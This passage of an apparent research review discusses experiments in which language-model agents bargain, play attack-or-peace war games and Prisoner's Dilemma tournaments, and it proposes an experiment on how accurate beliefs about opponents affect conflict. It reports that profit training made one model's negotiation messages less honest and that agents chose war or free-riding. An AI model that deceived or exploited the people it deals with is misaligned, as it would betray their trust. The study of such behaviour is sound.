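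A weakness like this might disappear as agents improve. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as an informed buyer, it pushed the average price down by 45 percent of the available gains, and its messages became less honest. When they trained one model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals than before, and the two sides' total gains fell by up to 14 percent of what was available. This evidence comes from one small model, which had not gained from ignorance before training.

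The study can't show whether information makes bargaining break down, at least for the untrained models. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was always possible, and the agents reached one in at least 97.5 percent of trials under every condition.

### Wars between language models

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) studied fighting directly by having GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play a game in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as either attacks. An agent does best by attacking a peaceful partner, next best if both stay peaceful, worse if both attack, and worst if it stays peaceful while its partner attacks.

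Each model played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 320. Chupilkin changed one rule at a time:

| Rules | Games that ended in war (out of 80) | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with a single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages, length unknown | 52 (65%) | 51 | 25 |
| Agents can send public messages | 34 (42.5%) | 33 | 27 |
| Three agents | 65 (81.3%) | 59 | 14 |
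| Agents know the game has ten periods | 80 (100%) | 60 | 28 |

The drop of 18 wars in the second row occurred entirely in the first period, when nearly all the wars began and before the agents had read any messages. The agents must therefore have been more peaceful because they knew they would be able to talk, not because they had learned anything about each other. Allowing messages mainly replaced mutual attacks with peace, and the number of games in which one agent attacked a peaceful partner didn't fall.

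The last row is close to an experiment on information. Every game stopped after ten periods at most, but only the agents in this row knew it. Chupilkin was therefore comparing the same game with and without a true public fact, and knowing that fact led the agents to war every time. Claude Sonnet went from no wars in 20 games to war in all 20. Many agents reasoned that they would attack in the last period, so they should attack in the one before, and so on back to the start.

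This public information harmed the agents, because they are worse off when both attack than when both stay peaceful. But it was about the length of the game, not the opponent. We also can't calculate how much the agents lost, because Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without giving them numbers.

### Thinking about an opponent is not the same as being right

Researchers have also studied what happens when language models reason about their opponents. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alongside simple programs. The models gave reasons for nearly 32,000 moves, and two other language models classified a tenth of these reasons.

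OpenAI's and Google's models referred to their opponent about equally often, in 75 and 77 percent of the reasons they gave. But when each match had a 75 percent chance of ending after every round, OpenAI's more advanced model never defected first, while Google's defected almost every time. How often a model refers to its opponent is therefore a poor guide to whether it will cooperate.

These tournaments didn't vary how accurately the models understood each other. The models decided when to discuss the opponent, and they may have done so most right after it defected. In that case, a link between discussing an opponent and retaliating against it wouldn't show that the discussion caused the retaliation. The two classifying models also used different standards for what counted as discussing the opponent. One required an explicit guess at the opponent's strategy, and the other accepted any reference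 to its past moves.

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, did control whether agents reasoned about each other. In 2,700 games, one agent proposed how to split $10 and the other accepted or refused, with up to five attempts. Some agents were told to predict the other's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Yadav and colleagues report that this brought the agents' behaviour closer to human norms. But most of the effects of the reasoning method did not hold up when they reanalysed the results to allow for similarities between related games. The instructions also gave agents no facts about their opponents, so an agent could follow them and still mispredict its opponent.

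Agents with accurate beliefs about each other may not use them. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that telling language models who their partner was in a coordination game changed their beliefs about the partner but had little effect on how well they did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a similar result from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), in which language models formed accurate beliefs about the other negotiator but failed to turn them into concessions.

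The effect of more information also depends on the game. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied how much agents learned about their peers. More information tended to help or make no difference when each agent's interests matched the group's. When agents could benefit from a shared fund without contributing to it, the group did best with no information, because free-riding spread when agents learned about their peers. In a version of that game with a threshold, the group's total payoff was 3,628 with no information, 3,057 with a moderate amount, 3,572 with somewhat more, and 2,793 with full information. An experiment that compared only two of these levels could have found that information helped, hurt, or made little difference, depending on which two it compared.

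### An experiment that would isolate accuracy

None of these experiments varies only the accuracy of one agent's picture of another. The signal example could be turned into one that does. Two language models would divide a prize, with numerical payoffs and a cost of fighting for each. The proposer would receive a signal about the responder's cost and be told how reliable it is. The experimenter would set that reliability at, for example, 50, 65, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent. The 50 percent signal would be the control because it carries no information.

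She should run the whole series twice, with high costs 30 percent of the time in the first and half the time in the second. In theory, as accuracy improves, fights will rise and then fall in the first series, where proposers start out cautious, and will only fall in the second. Running both would guard against mistaking a general effect of the instructions for an effect of information. It would also show whether the models are cautious without a signal.

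Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for judging an agent's reasoning about others by whether its beliefs are accurate, since agents often act against what they believe. So in each game, the proposer should state how likely it thinks each possible demand is to succeed before making one. If a more accurate signal doesn't change how often the players fight, the experimenter can then tell whether the proposer misread the signal or understood it and didn't act on it. She should record fights and each side's payoff separately, and average the responder's payoff over both levels of cost, because the theory predicts that responders with high costs will bear the entire loss.

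The experimenter could tell only some responders about the signal, to separate the effect of what the proposer knows from the effect of what the responder believes. In theory, telling them makes no difference if they see the demand before they reply. It could matter a great deal if both sides state their claims at the same time, so the experiment also needs a version where they do.

A researcher would need about 460 games at each level of accuracy to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 21 percent risk of a fight from a 14 percent risk, at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 80 games at each level, the number Chupilkin ran under each set of rules, she could easily detect a jump from no fights to 21 percent, but she could miss the decline that should follow.

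Copies of one model may also understand each other unusually well, so the experiment should include different models. In the auctions run by Erdogan and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gained from exact values when it played copies of itself, but every pairing of Gemini with another company's model lost. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested agents with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations. The contest did not vary what agents knew about their partners, but the same approach would suit this experiment.

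A signal from the experimenter is still an artificial substitute for prediction. In a second stage, the proposer could test its demands on a copy of the responder, and the experimenter could vary the number of trial runs from none to dozens. The proposer would then make its own predictions, and the experimenter could check their accuracy against what the responder did. Some responders should know about the trial runs and be free to change their plans, because a rival outside the laboratory could also find out and adapt.

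If cautious proposers fight more with a 70 percent signal than with a useless one, partial accuracy is dangerous for these models. If they don't, they might be proposing a nearly even split regardless of the signal. That would be only slightly reassuring, because training for profit made Qwen3-8B much more likely to exploit its information. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with agents trained to maximise their own payoffs.
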